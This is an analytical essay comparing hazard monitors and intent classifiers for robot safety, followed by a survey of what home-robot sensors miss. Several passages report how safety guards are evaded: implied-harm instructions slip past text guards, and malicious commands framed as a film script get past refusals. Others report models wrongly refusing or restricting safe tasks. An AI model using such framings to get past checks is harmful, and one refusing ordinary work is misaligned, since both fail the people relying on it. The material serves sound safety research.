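Ignoring intent makes a monitor faster and harder to manipulate. But even if it correctly identifies every kettle, knife and stove, it can't tell what the user wants them for, so it misses harmful requests that create no physical danger. How much this matters depends on how often people make such requests and whether an intent classifier would catch them.

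### Four combinations of purpose and danger

A user's purpose can be benign or harmful, and the physical situation can be safe or dangerous. The table shows the four combinations for the robot that carries a kettle past a seated man.

| Purpose | Physical situation | Example | Which monitor can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Safe | The robot brings the kettle for tea by a wide route | Nothing to catch |
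| Benign | Dangerous | The robot brings the kettle for tea but passes close to the man's face | Hazard monitor |
| Harmful | Safe | The robot takes a wide route and delivers the kettle to a user who means to injure someone | Intent classifier |
| Harmful | Dangerous | The user directs the robot itself to injure the man | Either |

The last column assumes that each monitor works well. The hazard monitor has to recognise a hot kettle, and the intent classifier needs some sign of the purpose in what the user says. When a harmful purpose leads the robot to do something physically dangerous, the hazard monitor is more dependable, because the boiling water gets closer to the man however the user words the request.

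Judging the user's intent correctly does not prevent harm if the robot fails to follow the instruction. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) points out that many safety instructions are prohibitions, such as not to touch a hazardous object. In its simulated scene, negation had no detectable effect on which task the model OpenVLA carried out. Someone who tells a robot not to touch a hot pan has a harmless purpose, so an intent classifier rightly approves the instruction, but the robot may touch the pan anyway. A hazard monitor can prevent this if it recognises that the pan is hot. If the forbidden object is a wet painting, which is not a physical hazard, the monitor needs to be given the prohibition as task information.

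Some evidence suggests that the physical scene matters more to a robot's safety than routine changes in wording. The benchmark *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 base scenarios covering physical, instruction and perceptual safety. It reports that varying the scene's structure or appearance degraded safety far more than ordinary variation in language did. Ordinary variation does not include wording meant to deceive, though, so the result provides little evidence about harmful purposes.

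### Refusing a command and avoiding a hazard

Language models that refuse harmful commands are often poor at making an innocent command safe. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the two abilities separately with a benchmark called EmbodyGuard. It contains 541 household scenarios with an openly malicious command and 402 in which the command is innocent but the situation hides a hazard. In one of the hidden-hazard scenarios, the user asks the robot to toast a sandwich that is still in flammable wrapping. The robot should remove the wrapping and then toast the sandwich, rather than refuse.

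Thirteen language models read each command along with a description of the scene. All but the smallest refused between 82.8 and 99.1 percent of the malicious commands, and all thirteen accepted every innocent one. The models then had to arrange a safe sequence of actions for the innocent commands. The best model, OpenAI's o1, succeeded in 44.75 percent of cases. It most often failed by leaving out a necessary step, which accounted for 34 of the 55.25 percentage points of failure.

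Another 12.25 points came from mistakes in using the formal planning language rather than in judging danger. The models are also old, and the newer ones that Cui and colleagues tested more often made the opposite mistake of restricting safe tasks. But the basic finding is still useful, because it shows that a high refusal rate for malicious commands is no evidence that a robot will handle a wrapped sandwich safely.

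### When the user only implies the harm

EmbodyGuard's malicious commands are explicit. Karne and Balaji tested what happens when users are less open about their purpose. For each of their five kitchen tasks, a language model wrote 15 harmful reasons. Each reason had three versions, which implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it as the user's aim. Each also had a harmless control of similar length. The wording of the task stayed the same. Two model-based checks tested whether the versions differed in explicitness and fitted the scene, and 51 of the 75 reasons passed.

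Three text guards built for chatbots (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard) then classified all the instructions. The researchers had set each guard to flag 1 percent of harmless chat prompts. For the robot runs, they chose seven reasons per task and ran every version from five starting layouts, for a total of 175 runs of π0.5 per version.

| Reason given | Flagged by the three guards | Judged harmful by people | Task completed by π0.5 |
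|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0% | 10% | 97.1% |
| Harm implied | 0–6% | 82% | 95.4% |
| Harm stated as a fact | 0–33% | 96% | 96.6% |
| Harm announced as the aim | 92–98% | 100% | 95.4% |

People saw the harm in most of the instructions the guards let through, so ambiguity does not explain most of the gap. The guards apparently depend on explicit wording. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before it answers, did no better. It flagged at most 2 percent of the implied requests under either of two policies.

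Probing the robot model's internal activations did not solve the problem either. A probe on π0.5 flagged 12 percent of the implied requests and 16 percent of the blunt ones. Probes on the language and vision-language models that the VLAs are built on separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly, but robot training weakened this separation, especially for implied harm. The information may still be present in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

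OpenVLA-OFT, the second VLA in the study, completed the task in 19 of 20 runs when the instruction gave no reason, but in none of the 560 runs that included a harmful or harmless reason. The extra sentence evidently caused the failures, so they don't show any sensitivity to harm, even though they make the model look much safer than π0.5.

Recalibrating the guards on 71 harmless robot instructions helped some guards far more than others. With WildGuard's threshold set to flag one of the 71, the robot completed 58 percent of the implied-harm runs without a flag. With the threshold set to flag seven, that share fell to 13 percent. Llama Guard 3 improved only from 75 to 62 percent. Qwen3Guard improved from 90 to 33 percent, but it also flagged 13 of the 51 harmless controls. These figures are imprecise because each threshold depends on only a few instructions. The 95 percent confidence interval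 around Qwen3Guard's 90 percent runs from 44 to 98 percent.

The study covers one simulated kitchen, five tasks and two VLAs, both fine-tuned on tasks from the same benchmark. Its human baseline comes from two annotators who knew to look for harm and agreed only moderately with each other. The harmful and harmless reasons also use different words, so a classifier trained on these instructions could separate implied harm from the controls very well just by counting words. A guard could therefore learn to pass this test without understanding consequences.

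A larger limitation of intent classifiers in general is that a user with a harmful purpose can leave it unstated. Every harmful instruction in the study included a reason. Without the reason, the instruction is identical to a harmless one, and neither a person nor a guard could tell the two apart from the words alone.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a much better classifier would raise mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 80 percent of harmful requests and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million requests:

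- 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 80 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 9,999 of them.

Only 80 of the 10,079 flags are right, or 0.8 percent. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the classifier catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Because p is tiny, the share of flags that are right depends mostly on f. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only from 0.8 to 1 percent. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could flag no more than about one in 12,500 harmless requests.

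The assumed 80 percent detection rate is close to what the human annotators achieved on implied harm, but they also judged 10 percent of the harmless controls to be harmful. At that false-alarm rate, only about one flag in 1,200 would be right. The annotators might flag far fewer requests in normal use, since three-quarters of the instructions they saw in the study were harmful.

If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of requests, a household that makes 20 requests a day would get a false alarm about every five days. That may be tolerable if the robot only asks a question, but not if it refuses the task or reports the user.

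The same calculation applies to hazard monitors, but with a different base rate. If one action in 100 is physically dangerous and the monitor has the same error rates, 45 percent of its alarms are correct. Dangerous actions may not be that common for every robot, but clumsy movements probably occur far more often than malicious requests. In doubtful cases, a hazard monitor can also make the robot slow down or take a wider route, so the user still gets the kettle.

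The rate of harmful requests also varies between users. A person who wants to hurt someone may make many of them, so several flags from one household are stronger evidence of harmful intent than a single flag. But using that pattern requires a record of what each household asks its robot to do.

### What physical measurements leave out

The case for considering intent rests partly on acts that cannot be morally judged by the movement alone. The chest compressions described earlier can cause the same fracture as an assault, but without them the patient would die. One argument is that harm cannot be a property of the physical movement at all, because whether an act harms someone depends on what would have happened otherwise and on whose purposes it serves. Cameras and force sensors cannot detect what would have happened otherwise or whether the person consented.

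In this case, a hazard monitor with fixed limits would wrongly stop the robot to protect the person's ribs, even though the chest compressions could save his life. Compressing an adult's chest takes several hundred newtons, more than the 280-newton limit used in the earlier collision example.

A patient in cardiac arrest has no pulse, while the victim of an assault usually has one. A monitor with a pulse sensor could therefore permit the higher force needed for resuscitation in most of the right cases without knowing anyone's intent. Shaving is a harder example because the physical state is the same with or without consent. A robot makes the same movements with the same blade whether the man asked for the shave or refused it, and better measurements of the razor's position would not reveal whether he consented.

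Some harm also happens later or somewhere else. A robot that leaves a garden gate open creates no danger within range of its sensors, but an hour later a toddler may wander through it to a pond. If the user made it clear that they wanted this to happen, an intent classifier could catch the request. If the user forgot about the toddler, or the robot failed to account for the child, there is no harmful intent to detect, and both kinds of monitor miss the danger.

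*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots need layered safeguards that take context into account, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists the three lines of defence the researchers propose: explicit rules for the AI model, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes information about safety.

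Much of the context in question is physical, although the point is sometimes read as a call to judge intent. Penn Engineering quotes the senior author, George Pappas, on requests that become dangerous "because of what's in the room". A hazard monitor that recognizes objects could use that information without considering the user's purpose.

Other context is harder to sense. Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) observe in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* that the same hallway may call for different behaviour depending on whether it is crowded and whether there is an emergency. A camera can count the people, but the robot may need an alarm or a person to alert it to an emergency.

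### VLESA: judging an action against a goal

A monitor can also infer a goal from what someone does. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLESA*, present a system that watches people through a camera worn on the body, as in smart glasses, and warns them before a dangerous action. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model examines up to eight video frames and infers what the person is trying to do.
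2. The same model predicts one, three or five actions the person might take next and writes each as a short sentence.
3. A smaller model, called the safety filter, receives the latest image, the inferred goal and each predicted action, and labels the action safe or unsafe.
4. The system uses these labels to decide whether to raise an alarm. It can also suggest a safe action from the list.

The notation used earlier for a hazard monitor, Δ(ŝ, u), does not include a goal. VLESA's filter, Q(I, a, g), takes the image I, the action a and the goal g, so it can classify picking up a knife as safe if the person is preparing food and unsafe if they are threatening someone.

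The main test used 189 of the generated videos from ASIMOV-2.0. With one predicted action per frame, VLESA raised an alarm at the exact moment human raters chose in 43 percent of the videos, and within half a second of it in 72 percent. A comparison system that used a general model with a written prompt as the filter reached 19 and 40 percent. With three predicted actions per frame, VLESA's figures rose to 67 and 96 percent.

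All of these videos contain a danger, so a system that sounded its alarm constantly would have scored 100 percent. A separate test on single images, half showing safe actions and half unsafe ones, gives a better estimate of how often false alarms occur. VLESA's filter caught 89.4 percent of the unsafe actions and wrongly flagged 9.8 percent of the safe ones. The comparison filter caught 35.1 percent and wrongly flagged 5.0 percent.

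Predicting more actions probably adds many false alarms. The video test counted an alarm if the filter labelled any predicted action unsafe. If the filter wrongly flags each safe action 9.8 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of three safe actions 27 percent of the time. The rule in VLESA's description instead raises the alarm only if every predicted action is unsafe. That rule would cause fewer false alarms but should miss more dangers than the 67 and 96 percent suggest.

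Hu and colleagues also report that choosing among the predicted actions increased the share of safe choices by 41 percentage points. But they used VLESA's own filter to classify choices as safe, and the much weaker comparison filter showed a 40-point gain when it was tested the same way, so this result does not show that people would be any safer.

More importantly, the tests do not establish that the inferred goal helps. A model created the unsafe examples for training and testing by editing safe actions while keeping the image and goal the same. A filter could learn to recognise these dangerous actions while ignoring the goal. The researchers varied the number of predicted actions and the model that predicts them, but neither comparison removes the goal. A better test would reverse Karne and Balaji's design for a hazard monitor by keeping the image and action the same, changing only the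 goal, and checking whether the verdict changes when it should.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the goal leads to wrong safety judgements. If VLESA infers that an attacker is cooking, it may classify the knife as safe. Its filter also misses about a tenth of unsafe actions, and its delay limits its use in situations that change quickly. The system gives no warning of a danger that it does not predict or cannot express with its fixed vocabulary of 219 verbs and 407 nouns.

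### Declared authorisation and predicted consequences

A robot may not need to guess at intent if an authorized person can declare it. A hospital could let staff use a badge to switch a robot to a resuscitation mode. The mode would replace the usual limits with ones that engineers prepared in advance, such as a higher force limit that applies only to the breastbone, only while a sensor detects no pulse and only for a set time. The hazard monitor would receive the new limits but not the reason for them, so it would still detect hazards without judging intent. VLESA's filter can already take a goal from a user or another system instead of inferring it from video.

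The authorisation should come through a separate channel that the driving model cannot control. If saying "I am a doctor" were enough to raise the force limit, an attacker could raise it the same way. For shaving, the person in the chair should give consent, and the robot should stop when he withdraws it, even if somebody else gave the instruction.

This approach depends on people with badges being honest and available. A nurse can misuse a badge, and at home there may be nobody with a badge when someone's heart stops. Designers would have to decide in advance whether a household robot may give chest compressions without authorisation, which could injure someone who had only fainted.

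Preventing delayed harm requires a monitor that predicts consequences. Karne and Balaji suggest that robot guards may need to reason about what an act will do, but leave testing such guards to future work. Such a monitor could learn that a toddler lives in the house and that the gate leads to a pond, then have the robot close the gate. Because it would treat careless and malicious users alike, it would also catch the accidental cases that an intent classifier misses.

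Karne and Balaji also note that the relevant context may not be visible in the scene. A robot serving a dish with nuts can see everyone at the table but not who is allergic. The further ahead a monitor predicts, the more it has to assume about people who are not there yet. Almost any kitchen knife could hurt someone eventually, so a monitor that blocked every remote possibility of harm would never let the robot unload knives from the dishwasher. Consequence prediction therefore needs a probability threshold and a time limit, both set to balance missed hazards against false alarms.

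### How the two kinds of monitor compare

A text guard can check an instruction before the robot moves, so a one-second delay makes the user wait but doesn't add to the robot's stopping distance. A hazard monitor has to keep up with the motion. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that delays in a safety check can make a correct decision ineffective. This problem also affects intent classifiers when the purpose becomes clear only partway through a task. VLESA's filter may generate up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning for each verdict, which could take too long when someone is reaching for a live wire.

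**Privacy.** An intent classifier has to process what people say, and it may work better with their earlier conversations too. A hazard monitor needs neither, but it isn't necessarily private, because an object-aware monitor needs cameras that record people's homes. A system like VLESA, which watches what people do and infers why, may be more intrusive than a text guard that reads one instruction and deletes it. Distance sensors and joint torque sensors reveal the least.

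**Wrongful refusal.** Intent classifiers can refuse harmless people because their words sound suspicious, and hazard monitors can block harmless tasks because they look dangerous. *EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh et al., 2026) stresses that a usable guard must not intervene in routine activity that only looks alarming. A chef using a long knife is one example. A hazard monitor can usually respond more mildly, such as by slowing the robot or changing how it holds the knife. An intent classifier can do little except refuse or ask what the user means, and an innocent user may reasonably resent being asked.

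Barez reports that, in his team's tests, AI-controlled robots easily rejected direct malicious commands but accepted hazardous ones framed as fiction for a film script. This framing cannot mislead a hazard monitor that receives no words. It may still change what the robot tries to do, but the monitor checks the resulting command against the same limits.

A monitor that never receives the user's instruction can't be deceived by it, but if it uses images, it can still be deceived by what it sees. *EgoSafetyBench*, a set of 1,200 scenarios seen from a robot's viewpoint, found that vision-language models used as safety monitors were susceptible to misleading visual cues. A sensor-only monitor avoids both kinds of deception, though someone could still cover its sensors.

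**Responsibility for errors.** Barez asks who is to blame if a robot injures someone: the user who gave the command, the company that built the body or the one that trained the model. He says product liability, warranty and consumer protection laws remain untested in such cases. Ignoring intent does not settle the question, but it makes some errors easier to trace. If the robot records its measurements, limits and commands, an investigator can rerun the hazard monitor and find out whether a sensor, a threshold or a calculation was at fault. Investigators could build a detailed timeline of the Uber crash because the car kept such a record.

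An intent classifier's mistakes are harder to prove than a hazard monitor's, because investigators would have to find out what the user really wanted. Stored conversations would help them, but keeping those records reduces users' privacy. A user whose harmful request gets past the classifier bears much of the responsibility for the result. When a hazard monitor misses a danger in an innocent request, nobody wanted the harm, so investigators are likely to focus on the people who built and installed the robot.

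### Letting either monitor stop the robot

A robot may need both monitors, since each catches cases that the other cannot. A filter on words is not enough on its own. According to *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, a paper on a voice-controlled exoskeleton arm, research on guardrails consistently finds that harmful or invented outputs can get past content filters, so physical safety requires several layers that back each other up.

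The safest basic rule is that a command may reach the motors only if both the hazard monitor and the intent classifier permit it. The robot must keep the kettle just as far from the man even if the classifier classifies the request as only a request for tea, and it must not carry out a task the classifier has stopped just because the hazard monitor finds a safe route.

Kim and colleagues propose a similar arrangement with two gates. A decision gate checks plans for unsuitable meaning or intent, and can reject a plan, request a new one or ask the user for clarification. An action gate checks every command against physical limits just before it reaches the motors, and nothing can bypass it. Because the decision gate may rely on a large, slow model, the action gate can apply more cautious limits until the decision gate finishes its check.

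Their decision gate covers semantic hazards as well as intent. Separating the two helps because a bad purpose and a physical danger require different kinds of stop. Suppose the intent classifier flags the user's purpose as suspicious when the robot is already holding a full kettle. Cutting the power could spill the water, so the classifier should only withdraw permission for the task. The hazard monitor then carries out the fallback and lowers the kettle onto a clear surface.

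The classifier must not be able to block the fallback. Otherwise, it could stop the robot from putting the kettle down because that movement is part of a suspicious task. The hazard monitor should still check every movement in the fallback for physical danger. Each stop should last until its own release condition is met. New camera images might release a stop for a blocked route, while a stop for a suspected harmful purpose might need a person's review.

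Using both monitors reduces missed cases only when both can detect the problem. Suppose the hazard monitor misses 10 percent of physical dangers and the classifier misses 20 percent of harmful purposes. If their errors are independent, together they miss 2 percent of requests that are both harmful and physically dangerous. They still miss 10 percent of the dangers in benign requests and 20 percent of harmful purposes that create no immediate danger. Using both also increases false alarms. If the hazard monitor needlessly stops 2 percent of harmless tasks and the classifier stops 1 percent, the robot needlessly stops almost 3 percent.

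Kim and colleagues warn about this accumulation with the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing still with the pan in its hand. In their alternative, a separate monitoring layer, which assesses risks for both gates, converts the hazard into a larger keep-out region around the child. If the action gate confirms that the robot can stay outside that region, the decision gate lets it continue, and the robot slows down and takes the pan to a more distant surface. Otherwise, the decision gate rejects the plan or asks a person for help. Kim and colleagues give this example in a position paper and did not test it in an experiment. The arrangement would be safe only if the monitoring layer could enlarge the region around the child but never shrink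 it below the action gate's own minimum.

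## How much must a robot sense outside a factory?

A monitor can enlarge the keep-out region around a child only after the robot has detected the child. In a factory, engineers make detection easier by controlling the surroundings. A robot in a home or on a street has to measure much of what those engineers fix in advance.

### What a factory cell supplies

Engineers who build a factory cell know the shape and weight of every part that will pass through it. They mount scanners and cameras to cover every approach, keep the light constant and the floor dry, and admit only adults trained to stay clear of the arm. Because nothing else belongs in the cell, the monitor can slow the robot for any unexpected object without identifying it.

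Sensors in factories still miss objects, but usually small ones. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a factory robot that projects a line of light onto the floor about 50 centimetres away and uses a camera to check the line for breaks. The system detected a shoe when it broke the line. It missed objects in fewer than 5 percent of trials, mainly very thin ones such as rubber bands and narrow zip ties.

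At home, the sensors move with the robot, and its own arm can block the camera's view of whatever it is reaching for, as Gao and colleagues point out. Sunlight moves across the floor during the day. The people there include toddlers and untrained visitors, and anyone may leave a cable, puddle or half-open glass door in the robot's way.

### What each sensor measures

A colour camera records reflected light in fine detail, so software can recognise a knife or a face. But it does not measure distance directly, and it works poorly in darkness or glare. A depth camera measures distance, either by comparing two views or by projecting infrared light and analysing the reflection. Comparing views requires visible texture, which a plain white wall lacks, and bright sunlight can swamp the projected infrared.

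Lidar times laser pulses, so it works in the dark and measures distance accurately over tens of metres. But it samples the world along separate beams, and a two-dimensional scanner covers only one horizontal plane. *Omobot* (2024), on a low-cost robot that looks for people who have fallen, reports one collision in 30 minutes of driving. It says such collisions can happen when, for example, the lidar detects an office chair's central stem but not its wider feet. In *Depth-Aware Path Planning and Collision Avoidance for Robotic Nursing Assistants* (2026), a hospital robot used a depth camera to detect and avoid a bottle and a low box on the floor, which a lidar scanning above them would miss.

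Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through smoke, fog and dust that scatter light. The shift in the echo's frequency gives an object's speed directly. People reflect radar fairly well because the body is mostly water. But a small antenna cannot focus the beam tightly, so the picture is coarse. The strong echo from a metal cabinet can also hide a person beside it.

Ultrasound bounces off hard surfaces, including glass, in any light. Clothing and curtains absorb some of it, a smooth slanted surface reflects it away from the sensor, and a thin object returns only a faint echo.

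A thermal camera records the infrared that surfaces emit, so people and animals stand out in the dark. It can underestimate the temperature of hot polished metal, which emits little infrared and mostly reflects the room. A steel pan at 200 degrees Celsius that emits a tenth as much infrared as a matt black one can appear to be at about 50 degrees.

Touch sensors detect solid objects that light and sound sensors miss, but only after contact. Gas sensors usually contain a metal oxide whose electrical resistance changes when certain gases react on its heated surface. *A Neuromorphic Electronic Nose Design* (Rastogi, Dennler and colleagues, 2024) describes them as portable, cheap and sensitive, but the gas has to reach the sensor first.

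| Hazard | Sensors that often miss it | Sensors more likely to detect it | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People partly hidden | Colour camera, if the legs are hidden | Lidar, radar or thermal camera, from any exposed part | Someone completely behind furniture |
| Small children | Camera software trained mostly on adults | Depth camera, thermal camera | A child under a blanket |
| Animals | Person detector, horizontal lidar | Depth camera, thermal camera | Thickly furred or cold-blooded pets, in thermal images |
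| Glass and mirrors | Lidar, depth camera | Ultrasound, software trained to recognise glass | Slanted panes |
| Thin wires | Lidar, depth camera, ultrasound | High-resolution camera | Wires against a cluttered background |
| Ledges | Horizontal lidar | Distance sensor angled downwards | Drops beyond its short range |
| Wet floors | Depth camera, lidar | Thermal camera, measurement of wheel slip | Liquid at floor temperature |
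| Hot surfaces | Colour camera, lidar | Thermal camera | Polished metal |
| Gas | Cameras, lidar, ultrasound | Gas sensor | Gas that has not reached the sensor |
| Live electricity | Any sensor that measures only shape | Magnetic-field or electric-field sensor | Shielded cables |

### People, children and animals

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight camera-based detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. At the same confidence threshold, the best detector missed 5.6 percent of the people and another, ALFNet, missed 34.1 percent. Hidden legs affected detection more than hidden faces. ALFNet's miss rate was 28.7 percentage points higher when a person's left ankle was hidden, but only 4.5 points higher when the left eye was. This is a problem for indoor robots, because tables, beds and kitchen counters hide legs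 far more often than heads.

A camera high on a wall can see over furniture, but detectors are bad at finding people from that angle. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a common detector found 43 percent of the pedestrians in one scene filmed from above and 26 percent in another. In a few frames filmed from almost directly overhead, it found 9 percent.

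Lidar does not need good light, but reducing its software's false alarms can also mean missing more people. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) compared two versions of a lidar detector in an orchard. The version that used only distances found 89 percent of people and made 101 false detections, including of a tree trunk and a rubbish bin. Adding the strength of each reflection cut false detections to 11 but lowered the share of people found to 83 percent.

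Children are harder to detect than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of images and found a significantly higher miss rate for children in 30 of the 32 combinations, with an average difference of 20.14 percent. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) suggests that detectors miss children more often because children look small in the image, appear less often in the training data, and run, play and bend down more than adults do.

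A monitor that applies a larger clearance to children must also recognise which people are children. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reports a six-camera trial of a system that estimates age mainly from faces. The system confirmed a child in 61 of the 128 video segments (48 percent) in which a child's face was detectable. The one well-placed camera captured a face for 35 to 39 percent of the people it tracked, and the other five for at most 1.9 percent. Moving those five cameras would have helped more than improving the model. A household monitor can avoid much of this problem by applying the child's clearance to each person until it has good evidence that the person is an adult.

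A sleeping cat looks nothing like a pedestrian, so a person detector will not detect it. A depth camera can show the cat as a raised patch, and a thermal camera can show it as a warm one, so the monitor can keep the robot away from it without identifying it as a cat.

### Glass, wires and ledges

A laser beam that hits glass may pass through, reflect as if from a mirror, or scatter back to the sensor. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* (2024) explains that the returning light is strongest when the beam hits the pane at a right angle and weakens quickly at other angles. A lidar can therefore detect the part of a glass wall directly opposite it and miss the rest.

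In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined a camera model that recognises glass with a lidar that locates the surrounding frame. They drove a robot 2.1 kilometres through nine scenes with glass doors, partitions and windows. Their best version detected 85.2 percent of the glass at some point, but only 71.4 percent while the robot was at least 5 metres away. Two earlier methods detected 61.0 and 44.4 percent overall.

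These figures come from a map with one-metre cells. Within 2 metres of the robot, the best version's map contained 89.1 percent of the glass at any given moment, and with half-metre cells it contained 81.3 percent. One earlier method covered 98.1 percent of this glass on the one-metre map, but it also marked an average of 290 empty cells as blocked, compared with 15 for *GlassGuard*. A robot using that method's map would hit less glass but often find no way through a room.

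Thin objects can fall between a sensor's measurements. A depth camera with 640 pixels across an 87-degree view covers about 9 millimetres per pixel at 3 metres, so a 5-millimetre cable spans about half a pixel. *UCorr* (2025) notes that existing drone sensors cannot reliably detect power lines and telephone wires, and that wires have few distinctive features in images. *Saranga* (2026) reduced the noise in a low-power ultrasound sensor so that a palm-sized drone could detect faint echoes. The drone succeeded in 17 of 21 trials among poles and other thin obstacles, but even the narrowest obstacle was much thicker than a phone charger's cable.

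Ledge sensors can have a short range. *Using a Distance Sensor to Detect Deviations in a Planar Surface* (2024) tested a cheap distance sensor on a table and found that it did not detect the edge at distances of 45 centimetres or more. If the sensor works reliably at 40 centimetres, the robot in the earlier ledge example could travel at no more than 0.93 metres per second, with no margin for error.

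### Wet floors, heat, gas and electricity

Depth cameras can miss spills. In *Perceiving and Reasoning About Liquids Using Fully Convolutional Networks* (2017), the liquid did not appear in the depth readings at all. Thermal cameras do better while a spill is warmer or cooler than the floor. In *Detecting spills using thermal imaging* (2025), Yeghiyan, Azar and colleagues trained a model on images of four drinks spilled in two rooms, and it classified every test image correctly.

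That result is probably a poor guide to performance in a busy kitchen. The test images came from the same two rooms as the training images, and Yeghiyan and colleagues kept heaters, sunlit patches and passers-by out of the thermal images. They acknowledge that a spill disappears from the thermal image once it reaches the floor's temperature, which a thin film does quickly.

A robot can also estimate how slippery a floor is from how much its wheels slip. In *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026), a wheeled robot repeatedly accelerated and reversed on five surfaces, including carpet and soap. Software identified the surface with 97.1 percent accuracy. The robot has to drive onto a slippery patch to detect it, but the monitor can then allow for weaker braking by keeping the robot farther from people and stairs.

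Gas sensors may respond too late to warn a moving robot. *High-speed odour sensing using miniaturised electronic nose* (2024) reports that improvements have cut response and recovery times from minutes or hours to seconds or tens of seconds. It also presents a sensor that can distinguish odour pulses only milliseconds long. Even a sensor that fast cannot detect a leak across the room until the gas reaches it.

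Electricity has no shape for a robot to detect, but alternating current produces a magnetic field around a conductor. *Grabbing power line conductors* (Vasiljević, Martinović and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that used two magnetic sensors to locate and grab a conductor from this field alone. The method cannot detect a live wire that carries no current, although touching one is still dangerous. An electric-field sensor responds to voltage instead. *Electric field measurements made on a robotic platform* (2021) reports tests with one mounted on a mobile robot. The team had to find a suitable position for the sensor and discharge the robot's wheels between runs, because static charge on the wheels could disturb the reading.

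### A barrier test on two legged robots

Avoiding contact can look like a solved problem, because barrier functions come with proofs and the calculations are fast. Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026), in *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a four-legged Ghost Robotics Vision 60. A general model read instructions such as "Go out the door, turn left, and stop at the bike" and proposed short moves. A lower layer then decided how the robot could carry them out:

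1. The robot's sensors build a map that gives the distance from any point to the nearest obstacle.
2. A planner generates 200 possible paths covering the next 2.5 seconds and refines them ten times.
3. The layer accepts a path only if, at every step of 0.05 seconds, each part of the robot keeps at least 95 percent of the clearance it had one step earlier.
4. If no path passes, the robot stops.

The third step is the barrier condition in discrete form, with α at about 1 per second. When the robot is half a metre from an obstacle, for example, it may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The check uses only the map and the proposed path, so it works as a hazard monitor.

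| Robot and test | Trials per setting | Collisions, barrier off | Collisions, barrier on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, fixed obstacle | 20 | 80% | 0% |
| G1, obstacle added during the run | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| G1, simple instructions | 75, shared with the next row | 33% | 0% |
| G1, complex instructions | | 50% | 0% |
| G1, long instructions in a larger space | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| Vision 60, simple instructions | Not given | 67% | 20% |
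| Vision 60, complex instructions | Not given | 91% | 8% |

The humanoid had no collisions in 175 trials with the barrier on. If those trials were independent and alike, the result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.7 percent. In the test with simple and complex instructions, the robot completed 75 percent of tasks with or without the barrier, so it did not avoid collisions just by refusing to move. The test with long instructions is weaker evidence for the barrier itself, because the researchers switched off the whole lower layer, including the route planner, for the comparison.

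The barrier did not make the general model better at the task. In the fixed-obstacle test, with the barrier on and Anthropic's Claude proposing the moves, the robot had no collisions but never completed its approach to the target.

On the Vision 60, the barrier greatly reduced collisions. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the remaining ones mainly to thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and areas that the robot's older lidar, a VLP-16, could not cover. That lidar scans in 16 layers about 2 degrees apart, which leaves 7-centimetre gaps between them at a distance of 2 metres. A tabletop 3 centimetres thick can fit inside such a gap. Its edge is then missing from the map, and the robot can hit the table even if the barrier calculation is correct.

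The humanoid's better lidar probably explains some of the difference between the robots. But the Vision 60 also worked outdoors, had a different body, and estimated its position differently. Its collision rate was unexpectedly higher on simple tasks than on complex ones, which may mean there were few trials.

The proof also depends on idealised assumptions like those described earlier, and Kulkarni and colleagues leave uncertain positions and moving obstacles to future work. Their results support the narrower claim that a slow robot can reliably avoid stationary obstacles in its map. One in five simple tasks on the Vision 60 still involved a collision, so the general problem of avoiding contact remains unsolved.

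### Do two sensors miss less than one?

Suppose two sensors each miss 5 percent of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or 0.25 percent. But some causes affect both sensors at once, such as a sofa that hides a child, a dirty cover or a shared power supply. Write m for each sensor's miss rate and c for the share of hazards that a common cause hides from both. If the other errors are independent, the combined miss rate is

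c + (m − c)² / (1 − c)

With m at 5 percent and c at 1 percent, the result is about 1.2 percent, almost five times the independent figure. A third sensor with the same weakness lowers it only to about 1.0 percent, and adding more cannot bring it below 1 percent. Adding a sensor that works differently is usually more useful. Lidar and depth cameras both depend on light, so both can miss glass, which ultrasound can detect. Ultrasound and lidar are a poor pair for detecting thin wires, however, because both receive very little back from a small surface.

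The number of false alarms depends on how the monitor combines the sensors. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm in 2 percent of safe situations, independently of the others.

| When the monitor raises an alarm | Misses, independent errors | Misses, with 1 point from a shared cause | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone detects a hazard | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Either of two sensors does | 0.25% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
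| Both of two sensors do | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0.04% |
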